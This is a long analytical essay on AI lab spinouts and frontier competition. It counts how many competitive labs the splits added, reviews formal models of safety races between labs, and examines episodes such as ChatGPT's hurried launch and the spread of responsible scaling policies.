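Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a lab that could compete with a $50 million training run in its first year would need about $290 million two years later and $1.7 billion two years after that. By then, its earlier models would be worth very little. Unless its revenue grows about as fast, the lab has to keep persuading investors to put in much larger sums.

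Adept is the clearest case. Albergotti attributes its retreat to the soaring cost of training, and all the money it had raised would have paid for perhaps one or two generations of competitive models. Inflection had much more money, but it had so few users that it was unlikely to raise the next few billion dollars. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could offer the founders the computing power they lacked and pay for it from profitable businesses.

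Training costs explain Character.AI's deal with Google better than they explain its bankruptcy. The company had stopped training its own models two years before it failed, and the cost of running chatbots for millions of people who paid little or nothing was enough to bankrupt it. A lack of funding does not obviously explain why xAI's co-founders left, since the company had raised $20 billion shortly before most of them did.

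Anthropic avoided this problem because its revenue grew quickly and because Amazon and Google financed it without taking voting rights. Mistral and Cohere have survived by spending much less and selling customers control over data and models instead of the best performance. Mistral is moving further in that direction with a shift towards data centres, which *AI to ROI News & Analysis* reported alongside the company's September funding round (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Safe Superintelligence has avoided the problem so far by not training at the scale of the largest labs, while Reflection has only just begun to face it. Reflection's contract with SpaceX alone is for $6.3 billion, more than three times the $2 billion it raised in 2025.

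## How many frontier competitors did the splits add?

The splits added one competitor by a strict count and two or three by a looser one. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Anthropic is a spinout in the sense used so far. Including OpenAI, which was founded partly by people who left Google, would add another, but the counts below treat it as a parent lab.

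### A measure and a cut-off

Training compute is a poor measure of which labs are at the frontier because labs differ widely in the performance they get from it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 operations to train, roughly a fiftieth as many as Grok 4, yet DeepSeek's model, released nine months later, scored slightly higher. A count based on compute would leave out every Chinese lab.

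Epoch's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, works better. Its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. A seven-point gap therefore now represents about six months of progress, down from more than a year.

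The table therefore sets the cut-off in months. A company is within six months of the frontier if its best released model scores at least as high as the world's best model did six months earlier. The other two columns work the same way. Each column lists only the companies it adds, with the running total in brackets and spinouts in italics.

| Date | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
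|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | OpenAI (1) | No others (1) | Google, Microsoft (3) |
| End of 2022 | OpenAI, Google (2) | No others (2) | DeepMind, *Anthropic* (4) |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI (1) | Google, *Anthropic*, DeepSeek, Microsoft, *xAI* (6) | Alibaba, Meta, *Mistral* (9) |
| 1 September 2026 | *Anthropic*, OpenAI (2) | Moonshot, Google, Alibaba (5) | *xAI*, DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai, *Thinking Machines* (10) |

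The last two rows come from Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026. Those scores start in 2023, so the first two rows are rough judgements based on the models labs had publicly described. Anthropic is the most debatable entry for 2022, because it had not yet released a model. But when Stanford researchers compared 30 language models that November, Anthropic's came third for accuracy, and the company had a better one in-house. The 2022 row lists DeepMind separately, although Google already owned it.

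### How much the cut-off matters

On 1 September 2026 the count was two, five or ten, depending on the cut-off. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 156.15, just below the 156.22 needed to be within six months, and Thinking Machines met the 12-month cut-off by 0.17 points. Epoch's error ranges are typically about two points either way, so the six-month count could plausibly be from two to eight. FutureSearch reasonably describes Thinking Machines as far from the frontier, and the company is in the table mostly because a 12-month cut-off is generous.

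The choice of cut-off affects Chinese labs most. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A 6-month cut-off excludes Chinese labs most of the time, while a 12-month one usually includes the best of them.

The date matters nearly as much. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI was within three months of the frontier, because no other company had yet released a comparable reasoning model. On 1 September 2024, before those models came out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would have qualified, and Google would have narrowly missed. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI was within three months of the frontier and Anthropic was not. This is partly because of the index, which probably underrates Anthropic's models because they are better at agent work than their general scores suggest.

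Other measures give different totals. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six labs had a model above 50 on a different index on 17 July 2026, up from two in early June. A cut-off of 55 would have left only Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot. Human votes make the field look closer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 22 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026. A 22-point gap there means that people prefer the higher-rated lab's answer about 53% of the time.

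A three-month count in early December 2026 probably gives three companies. Gemini 4 has brought Google back up, and Moonshot is a borderline case. The count will fall to one if no other company matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by early February 2027. Globaia, a data-visualisation group that charts Epoch's index, shows Fable 5.2 setting a record of 174 in November. Epoch's September trend line pointed to about 168 for that date, but part of the difference may be because Epoch has since recalculated the whole scale.

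### Companies founded and competitors gained

The gross number is much bigger. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs, excluding older spinouts such as Anthropic and Cohere. Some of the neolabs came out of universities, but most have founders from the large labs.

At the 12-month cut-off, three spinouts qualified at the end of 2024 and three in September 2026. In between, investors put tens of billions of dollars into new labs. Thinking Machines joined the list, and Mistral dropped off because its best model in Epoch's data scored 142.5, below the required 150. The total number of qualifying labs rose from nine to ten, as Moonshot and Z.ai also joined and Microsoft dropped off. Microsoft may have dropped off only because Epoch's data has no recent Microsoft model.

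A net count should also subtract any rivals that the splits removed, but they removed few, if any. Inflection ended up strengthening Microsoft, and Adept ended up strengthening Amazon, but neither startup was at the frontier when its founders left. SpaceX had no frontier lab before it absorbed xAI, so that merger changed who owned a competitor without removing one. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023, mainly in response to ChatGPT. None of the parent labs has permanently dropped out of the competition.

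By this count, dozens of splits produced a net gain of one leader, plus xAI if being near the frontier is enough and Thinking Machines if being a year behind is enough. Company value is even more concentrated than model leadership. *The AI 100* (2026), a ranking of private AI companies by Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners from just before Anthropic's share sale, values Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion, together slightly more than half of the roughly $3.5 trillion for all 100 companies.

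### Did the departures slow the parent labs?

If a spinout weakens its parent enough, the number of strong competitors stays the same. Meta is the most likely example. Its first Llama paper had 14 authors, but by May 2025 only three still worked at Meta, and several had gone to Mistral. Llama 4 had disappointed the month before. Epoch's scores put Meta more than a year behind the frontier from September 2025 until it released Muse Spark in April 2026.

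The timing doesn't fit very well, though. Mistral's founders left in the spring of 2023, but the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, scored only one point below the best model in the world. Llama 4's problems therefore came later. Meta recovered from them within about a year by hiring other people at enormous expense, which suggests that a company with enough money and chips can replace even a strong team.

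OpenAI shows even less sign of damage. It lost Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman, Mira Murati and several other senior people between May and September 2024. It then led Epoch's index on all but 39 of the 635 days from the release of its first reasoning models that September until June 2026. Some of the people who left had helped to start the work on reasoning models, so the early part of the lead partly reflects what they did before leaving, but the second year is harder to explain that way.

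xAI is an extreme case because all eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders had left by March 2026. Its next model, Grok 4.3 Beta, scored three points below the one it had released in February. By August Grok 4.6 had gained seven points on Grok 4.3 Beta, about as much as the frontier normally gains in six months. Either the co-founders had become less important to the work, or the merged company's compute and new staff made up for them.

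Research on other professions suggests that departures hurt those left behind. *Who Leaves, Where to, and Why Worry?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2012) used employment records from American legal services and found that a firm's performance suffered more when employees left to start a new firm than when they joined an existing one, presumably because founders take colleagues and clients with them. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover.

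An effect of 5–8% would be very hard to see in an AI lab that was doubling its compute every year. So the AI record rules out a collapse after a split, but OpenAI could still have lost a few months of progress each time. That would be a large loss, because after GPT-4 no model led Epoch's index for much longer than three months.

### The frontier without Anthropic

The crudest way to estimate Anthropic's effect is to delete its models from Epoch's data. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to 1 September 2026, the lead changed hands nine times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Five of those changes involved Anthropic. Without its models, OpenAI would have led for almost the whole period. Meta would have led for 14 days in the summer of 2024, and Google for a total of 39 days over two stretches in 2025.

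| | Share of days in the lead, March 2023 to August 2026 | Share without Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 96% |
| Anthropic | 16% | None |
| Google | 3% | 3% |
| Meta | None | 1% |

Measured by days in the lead, the field without Anthropic would have been closer to having a single leader than to being a duopoly. But this measure exaggerates small differences. Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4 by 0.3 points, far less than the error in either score. Google was also often close behind and had the money to stay close.

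Deleting the models also assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way, which is unlikely. If the Amodeis and their colleagues had stayed and worked productively, OpenAI would have kept the people who led GPT-3 and helped discover the scaling laws. It might have finished GPT-4 sooner, and it would not have lost Schulman or Jan Leike to Anthropic in 2024. There would then be fewer leading labs, and OpenAI would be further ahead.

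However, it is hard to see how Dario Amodei's group could have stayed at OpenAI and worked productively. OpenAI had refused his conditions for staying, so keeping the group would have meant continuing the quarrel or removing Greg Brockman. If the group had won arguments about safety, it might also have slowed OpenAI down. It could instead have left for Google, which would have strengthened the company most able to challenge OpenAI.

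Without Anthropic, its backers would also have spent their money elsewhere. Amazon and Google have put about $41 billion into the company. Google would probably have spent more on Gemini. Amazon would have had good reason to finance another independent lab, because it had no strong model of its own. At the end of 2024, its Nova Pro was more than ten points behind Anthropic's best model. Cohere and Adept were both available, but neither had a team as experienced with very large models as Anthropic's. A third leader seems less likely than not, but far from impossible.

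In November 2023, OpenAI's board discussed merging with Anthropic. The two were then the strongest independent labs, and a combined company would have competed with Google and very few others.

### Why most entrants did not become competitors

Compute is the usual explanation. Epoch AI finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all of their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, so a lab doesn't need to own chips, but it does need a cloud company willing to commit a very large number of them. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic, and Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave supply OpenAI.

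Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that Anthropic probably had more than a million. At $3 an hour per chip, a billion dollars would rent about 38,000 H100s for a year, or 2% of OpenAI's total. The $40 billion that Radical's neolabs have raised over three years would rent about 1.5 million. If they pooled all of it and spent nothing on salaries, they could match OpenAI's 2025 computing power for slightly less than a year.

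Entry was far cheaper when Anthropic began. Radical calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised only $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT.

Compute explains why the newcomers aren't leading, but it explains less well why so few are within a year of the leaders. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power by Epoch's estimate, yet they are four of the ten companies that make the 12-month cut-off. The comparison is imperfect because they can rent more computing power abroad and Alibaba is a giant company. But DeepSeek and Moonshot made the cut-off with training runs that a well-funded neolab could afford.

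Many neolabs, such as Periodic Labs, are absent because they aren't trying to build a general-purpose model. Most of the others are very young.

### A duopoly broken up, or a single exception

One argument for the splits is that two of the three leading labs at the end of 2026 exist because people left other organizations, if OpenAI counts. Google had most of the talent in 2015, and without any departures it might have had the frontier almost to itself. The extra competitors have also been close enough in performance to matter to customers. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored three points below Fable and cost $0.94. Two companies with comfortable leads would have had less reason to offer such low prices.

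One can still argue that the other splits changed little. Between early June and mid-July 2026, Z.ai, xAI, Meta and Moonshot joined OpenAI and Anthropic above 50 on that index. Of those four, only xAI began as a spinout, and its founder was already one of the richest people in the world. The new competition in 2026 came mostly from China and from companies that were already huge.

The second view better describes the splits since 2021, while the first is right about the two earlier ones. Only one of the dozens of attempts was an important success, but it changed who leads the field. Whether having a third leader makes the field safer is a separate question.

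It is too early to rule out the labs founded in 2025 and 2026 as frontier competitors. Anthropic first took the lead in February 2024, about three years after its founding, so a lab founded in 2025 would match that pace by taking the lead in 2028. But it would have to catch up with a frontier that is moving more than twice as fast as the one Anthropic caught.

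## In theory, does one more lab make a race more dangerous?

In theory, another lab usually makes a race more dangerous if it is much like the others. Most formal models of AI races predict that labs take less care as their number grows, with a few narrow exceptions. But these models generally assume that the new lab has its own skills and chips, takes nothing from existing labs, and has the same attitude to risk as its rivals. A spinout takes people from a lab that is already in the race, and its founders may have left because they wanted more caution.

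### The basic model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described the game that much of the later work builds on. Teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The game has five symbols:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is the range of capability, which sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.
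- *s* is a team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, or how much a team minds a rival winning.

A team's score is its skill minus its precautions (*c* − *s*), and the highest score wins. Going from full precautions to none therefore adds one point, which equals the whole range of skill when µ is 1 and a quarter of it when µ is 4.

The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

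In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The result depends on what the teams know. In the table, *k* is *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, and Δ is the leader's capability minus the runner-up's.

| What each team knows | Safety level it chooses, up to 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ ≥ *en* |
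| Only its own capability | *c*/*k* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if µ < *k*, otherwise *k*^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* for the leader | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*) if µ ≥ *e* |

The first row is the easiest to derive. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The expected loss is ε/*n*, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and that win is now more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*).

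When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the top two matter. If the leader has safety level *s* and a capability lead of Δ, the runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the share of the value it loses when a rival wins. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving it one.

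The next table applies the formulas to two teams and then to five.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, *e* = 1 | µ = 4, *e* = 1 | µ = 4, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50%, then 80% | 0%, then 20% | 0%, then 0% |
| Only its own | 67%, then 83% | 8%, then 33% | 4.7%, then 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67%, then 83% | 23%, then 45% | 12%, then 27% |

The model assumes that a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts. The comparison between two teams and five is more informative.

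An extra team always raises the risk when capabilities are public, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer together. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, an extra team makes no difference until *n* exceeds µ/*e*, after which it raises the risk.

An extra team can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability. Weak teams then cut the most corners, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. But each team also cuts more corners because it has more rivals. With µ = 4 and enmity *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to about 3% with three or four, then rises to 4.0% with five and 6.4% with six. At full enmity, five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 7.3, where the risk with two teams is already down to 2.5%, so this exception is a poor reason to welcome a new lab into a race that looks dangerous.

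Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, but that result is fragile. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a two-player version of the model, so that a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads almost decide the race. Rivals who learn that they are far apart have less reason to take risks, and this usually outweighs the added danger when they learn that they are close.

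### More labs in recent models

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a theoretical race in which each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A disaster at any lab ruins all of them, and labs that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize.

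| Racing labs | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95%, the maximum allowed | 15 months | 81% |

A lab with more rivals has more to gain by arriving early, and it takes account of a smaller share of the danger. There is little reason to trust the size of the effect, because Gan set the three-lab row in advance, taking the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario. The direction of the effect is more reliable. This version assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own fixed danger, individual labs can slow down as rivals join, but total risk still rose with every lab from one to five because a disaster could start in more places.

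### When the new lab comes out of an old one

In both models, adding a lab doesn't change the capabilities of the others. But a spinout's founders take some of their parent lab's capability with them, so the effect on risk depends on which lab they leave. Suppose capabilities are public, enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.6, which gives a 40% risk. If departing founders cut its lead to 0.2, the risk doubles to 80%. If they leave the runner-up instead, the leader's lead may grow and the risk may fall, as long as the spinout doesn't become a closer rival than its parent was.

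Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to modelling a split. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the firms together move more of it from safety to speed, so AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

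Spinouts also attract money that their parent labs would never have received, so total funding grows. In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may make the outcome safer because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. A well-funded new lab is therefore less worrying if it is the second or third than if it is the tenth.

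A split can also turn one strong lab into two trailing ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races between states, suggests that this may do little harm, because a laggard that is not very capable avoids risky technology unless it catches up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), however, participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the fast, unsafe option. Taking risks in that game gave them a real chance of catching up, which a lab a year behind the frontier may not have.

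### A more careful newcomer

Founders who leave over safety hope to make the race safer by joining it. One way to test this in the basic model is to add a third team that always takes full precautions. With µ = 1, *e* = 1 and nobody knowing any capability, the risk is 50% with two ordinary teams and 67% with three. With two ordinary teams and one fully careful team, it is almost exactly 50%. The careful team wins less than 4% of the time, so it does almost nothing to reduce the risk.

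If one of the two original teams becomes careful instead, the other can adopt a safety level of about 0.82, and the risk falls to 12%. In this model, dissenters who can change their existing lab's course reduce the risk far more than those who found a careful rival.

Gan's results are similar. If one of three racing labs almost stops capability research, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that held all three labs to the same low share would cut the risk to 6%. With only two racing labs, the risk is 53%, slightly lower than when the careful lab is present. The careful lab mainly has very little effect, and this small difference doesn't show that it does harm, because some of the difference comes from how Gan divides the danger among labs.

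Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They find that a government project that puts safety before speed can improve the outcome in some conditions. A firm that credibly commits to caution should also lead its rivals to slow down, but a private lab that must keep raising money will find it harder than a government would to make that commitment believable.

A lab's confidence in its own safety can also make it hurry. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who each decide when to deploy AGI, with nearly all the benefit going to the first. A disaster would hurt both equally, so its size cancels out when a player compares going first with going second, unless the player believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. That belief gives the player an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the damage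 from a disaster times the difference between the two AIs' chances of success.

For example, suppose deployment costs 1, a disaster would cost 10, and a lab thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe. If it thinks its rival's AI is equally safe, it deploys once AGI is worth 1.11. If it thinks the rival's AI has only an 85% chance of being safe, it deploys once AGI is worth 0.56. The five-point difference in confidence halves the threshold, and a worse disaster would lower it further. If the lab is right that its AI is safer, a win for it is still better than a win for the rival. If both labs believe they are safer, both rush and at least one is wrong. However, Tan assumes that the rival is already racing and will not wait. A lab that could persuade its rival to wait would have much less reason to hurry.

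### Copying and agreeing

In the basic model, one lab's precautions never make another lab's AI safer. In practice, a rival can adopt a published safeguard, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes joint safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Sharing safety research should lower the risk, but by less than it first appears, because labs may respond by racing faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up and the risk ends at 66%.

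Sharing can also tempt labs to leave safety work to others. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the outcome depends on the loser's safety work, because each side bears the full burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

Labs may copy each other's caution or carelessness as well as their techniques. In the experiment on falling behind, players' choices depended on what their opponent had just done. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary version of the game, in which successful strategies spread. The most common strategy is to be unsafe every time when the maximum risk to a winner who cut corners is 10%, and to start safely and then copy the opponent when it is 90%. Only a winner who cut corners bears this risk, just as only the careless developer does in *To regulate or not* (2019).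 Labs have less reason to start safely when a disaster would hit all of them.

Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game in groups of three to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern varied by model. The results are weak evidence of how companies behave, because models that could state the rules sometimes made mistakes about the current state of the game.

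An extra lab makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep. If each lab independently has a 95% chance of complying, two labs both comply 90% of the time and five all comply 77% of the time. The temptation to cheat grows too. Gan calculates that with two labs, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes 20 times as much danger as a joint rule would require. The multiple rises to 33 with three labs and 42 with four.

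Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that two profit-seeking firms can sometimes restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses whenever it gets too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can persist. Restraint is harder when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds.

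Someone therefore has to monitor every lab. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a pause between two countries can hold only while the monitoring it needs costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In one example, the pause lasts about 19 months, because growing compute lets a country that cheats catch up sooner and leaves less time to respond. Each new lab would presumably add to the cost of monitoring.

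How much danger one more lab adds depends on who has to join an agreement on restraint. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) counts universities, nations and open-source communities among the parties whose restraint matters, as well as AI companies. One more lab hardly changes a list that long, but a fourth lab would make a big difference to an agreement among three leading labs.

### What would have to be measured

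To apply the basic model, a researcher would first need to know how close the labs are, preferably in months. Public test scores give a rough estimate, but they don't cover models that labs have not released.

The researcher would also need to know how much time precautions add. If skipping all of them would bring a model out six months sooner, a leader three months ahead has a Δ of 0.5. That leader takes half the possible precautions at full enmity and all of them at an enmity of 0.5. If precautions add only three months, the same leader takes all of them even at full enmity. Only the labs have the schedules needed to estimate the delay, and a lab that wants to look careful has a reason to exaggerate it.

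Enmity is the hardest to measure, although ownership gives some indication of it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by AI firms to share extreme profits, which should make losing less painful. In Tan's model, giving the loser a quarter of the prize doubles the value at which a player deploys, and an equal split removes the reason to go first. By this logic, Google, which owns more than a tenth of Anthropic, should mind an Anthropic victory less than OpenAI does. How a spinout begins probably matters too. Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop when the startup's founders left Google, so each company has some reason to want the other to do well. Founders who left because they distrusted the parent lab's leaders may see those leaders' success as almost as bad as a disaster, which would put their enmity close to 1.

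## What does the record show about spinouts and racing?

The models in the previous section predict that a new rival makes other labs hurry. In the best-known example, OpenAI reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT because of a chatbot that Anthropic had held back.

### ChatGPT and the rumour about Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI was also working on chatbots, and its managers at one point considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 they heard rumours of Anthropic's project. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Sam Altman then ordered staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, according to a June 2026 report carried by Inside Retail. ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

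In early 2023, OpenAI's staff gave other reasons for launching ChatGPT. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that they saw it as a "research preview" of two-year-old technology, which would let them collect public feedback and fix flaws. Forbes reported that Altman had shelved the chatbot the previous autumn in favour of more specialised tools, but changed his mind when those failed to catch on and image generators such as Stable Diffusion were attracting a lot of interest. Willison (2025) recalls that Greg Brockman told Forbes nobody at OpenAI was "that enamored by it". In some later recollections, John Schulman, not Altman, made the final decision to launch.

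These accounts are mostly compatible. The wish for feedback explains why OpenAI wanted to release a chatbot, and the rumour explains why it allowed only two weeks. But Reuters' sources were anonymous and spoke more than three years later, when both companies were preparing to sell shares. The rumour probably affected the date, but it is hard to say how much.

It can't have changed the date by much. If OpenAI had kept to the plan it was considering, the public would have got its chatbot 15 weeks later, when GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. Other companies were close as well. Meta had released its BlenderBot chatbot three months before ChatGPT, and Yann LeCun said people found it boring "because it was made safe", according to *Google and Meta moved cautiously on AI. Then came OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. Character.AI had opened its app to the public in September.

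AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says that ChatGPT's release probably pushed rivals to deploy their own models, and notes that Google launched Bard in March 2023. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the technology was already further along than the public knew. The hurry to release ChatGPT that November therefore mostly brought forward the public attention and investment that followed, by up to a few months.

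In October 2023 Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, co-wrote a paper arguing that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting" by delaying Claude until another company had released something similar. Altman objected to the paper, and a few weeks later Toner voted to dismiss him. Holding Claude back was a sacrifice, because Anthropic might have had ChatGPT's success. But if Reuters' sources are right, the delay did not prevent a rush, because OpenAI reacted to a rumour that a rival had a chatbot. Anthropic had made no public promise to keep Claude off the market.

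### Did Anthropic push the frontier?

In March 2023, Anthropic published a statement of its views on safety. The company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it was releasing Claude at that point because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A month later, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day. The pitch also predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

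When Claude 3 Opus narrowly overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Some supporters said Dario Amodei had told them privately that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a release. The company's published policies contained no such promise. His listeners may have mistaken his intentions at the time for a lasting commitment, but Anthropic had raised money and hired people partly on its reputation for caution, so it should have cleared this up sooner.

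The first of Anthropic's two defences is its long-standing argument that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. The argument supports staying near the frontier but not leading it, since a model a few months behind the best would show most of the same problems.

The second part is influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says the strategy works better for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

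Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think getting others to match them is worth the extra speed. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example. The disagreement therefore depends on how much influence Anthropic gains by moving from second place to first. Nobody has measured this, and the recruitment story comes only from Amodei.

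Reporters have described several occasions when one lab hurried or changed its plans because of another. The Reuters report is the source for the two cases below in which OpenAI reacted to Anthropic and the one in which Anthropic reacted to OpenAI.

| Date | Lab that reacted | Rival | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Released ChatGPT after two weeks of hurried work |
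| Early 2023 | Google | OpenAI | Launched Bard |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Google | Announced GPT-4o the day before Google's developer conference |
| Late 2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Moved researchers to reasoning models |
| January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Brought some releases forward |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Google | Declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Put more resources into its coding product |

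OpenAI reacted to Anthropic twice, to Google twice and to DeepSeek once. The list is incomplete because labs have little reason to admit that they hurried. Still, it suggests that OpenAI would have had rivals even without any spinouts. The clearest evidence of rushed safety work also involves Google. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's safety staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

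The technology would have kept improving anyway. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. The faster progress since September 2024 began with OpenAI's reasoning models, and Anthropic was following OpenAI at that point. Anthropic's effect on speed is easier to see in 2026, when it led in coding and OpenAI was trying to catch up. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the company behind the Arena leaderboard, told Reuters that when either OpenAI or Anthropic releases something, people now expect a release from the other.

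### A safety policy that spread and then loosened

The best evidence for a race to the top is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a new level before the safeguards for that level were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release.

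OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. About a dozen had done so by the end of 2025. California then required the largest developers to have such frameworks.

Anthropic was first, but it was not the only influence. The evaluation team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, had helped develop the idea and published its own explanation the same month. The British government asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI would probably have written something similar within a year or so anyway, though perhaps with less detail. Anthropic's case for building frontier models rests partly on the influence it gains by doing so,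 yet a nonprofit that trained no models contributed much to this idea.

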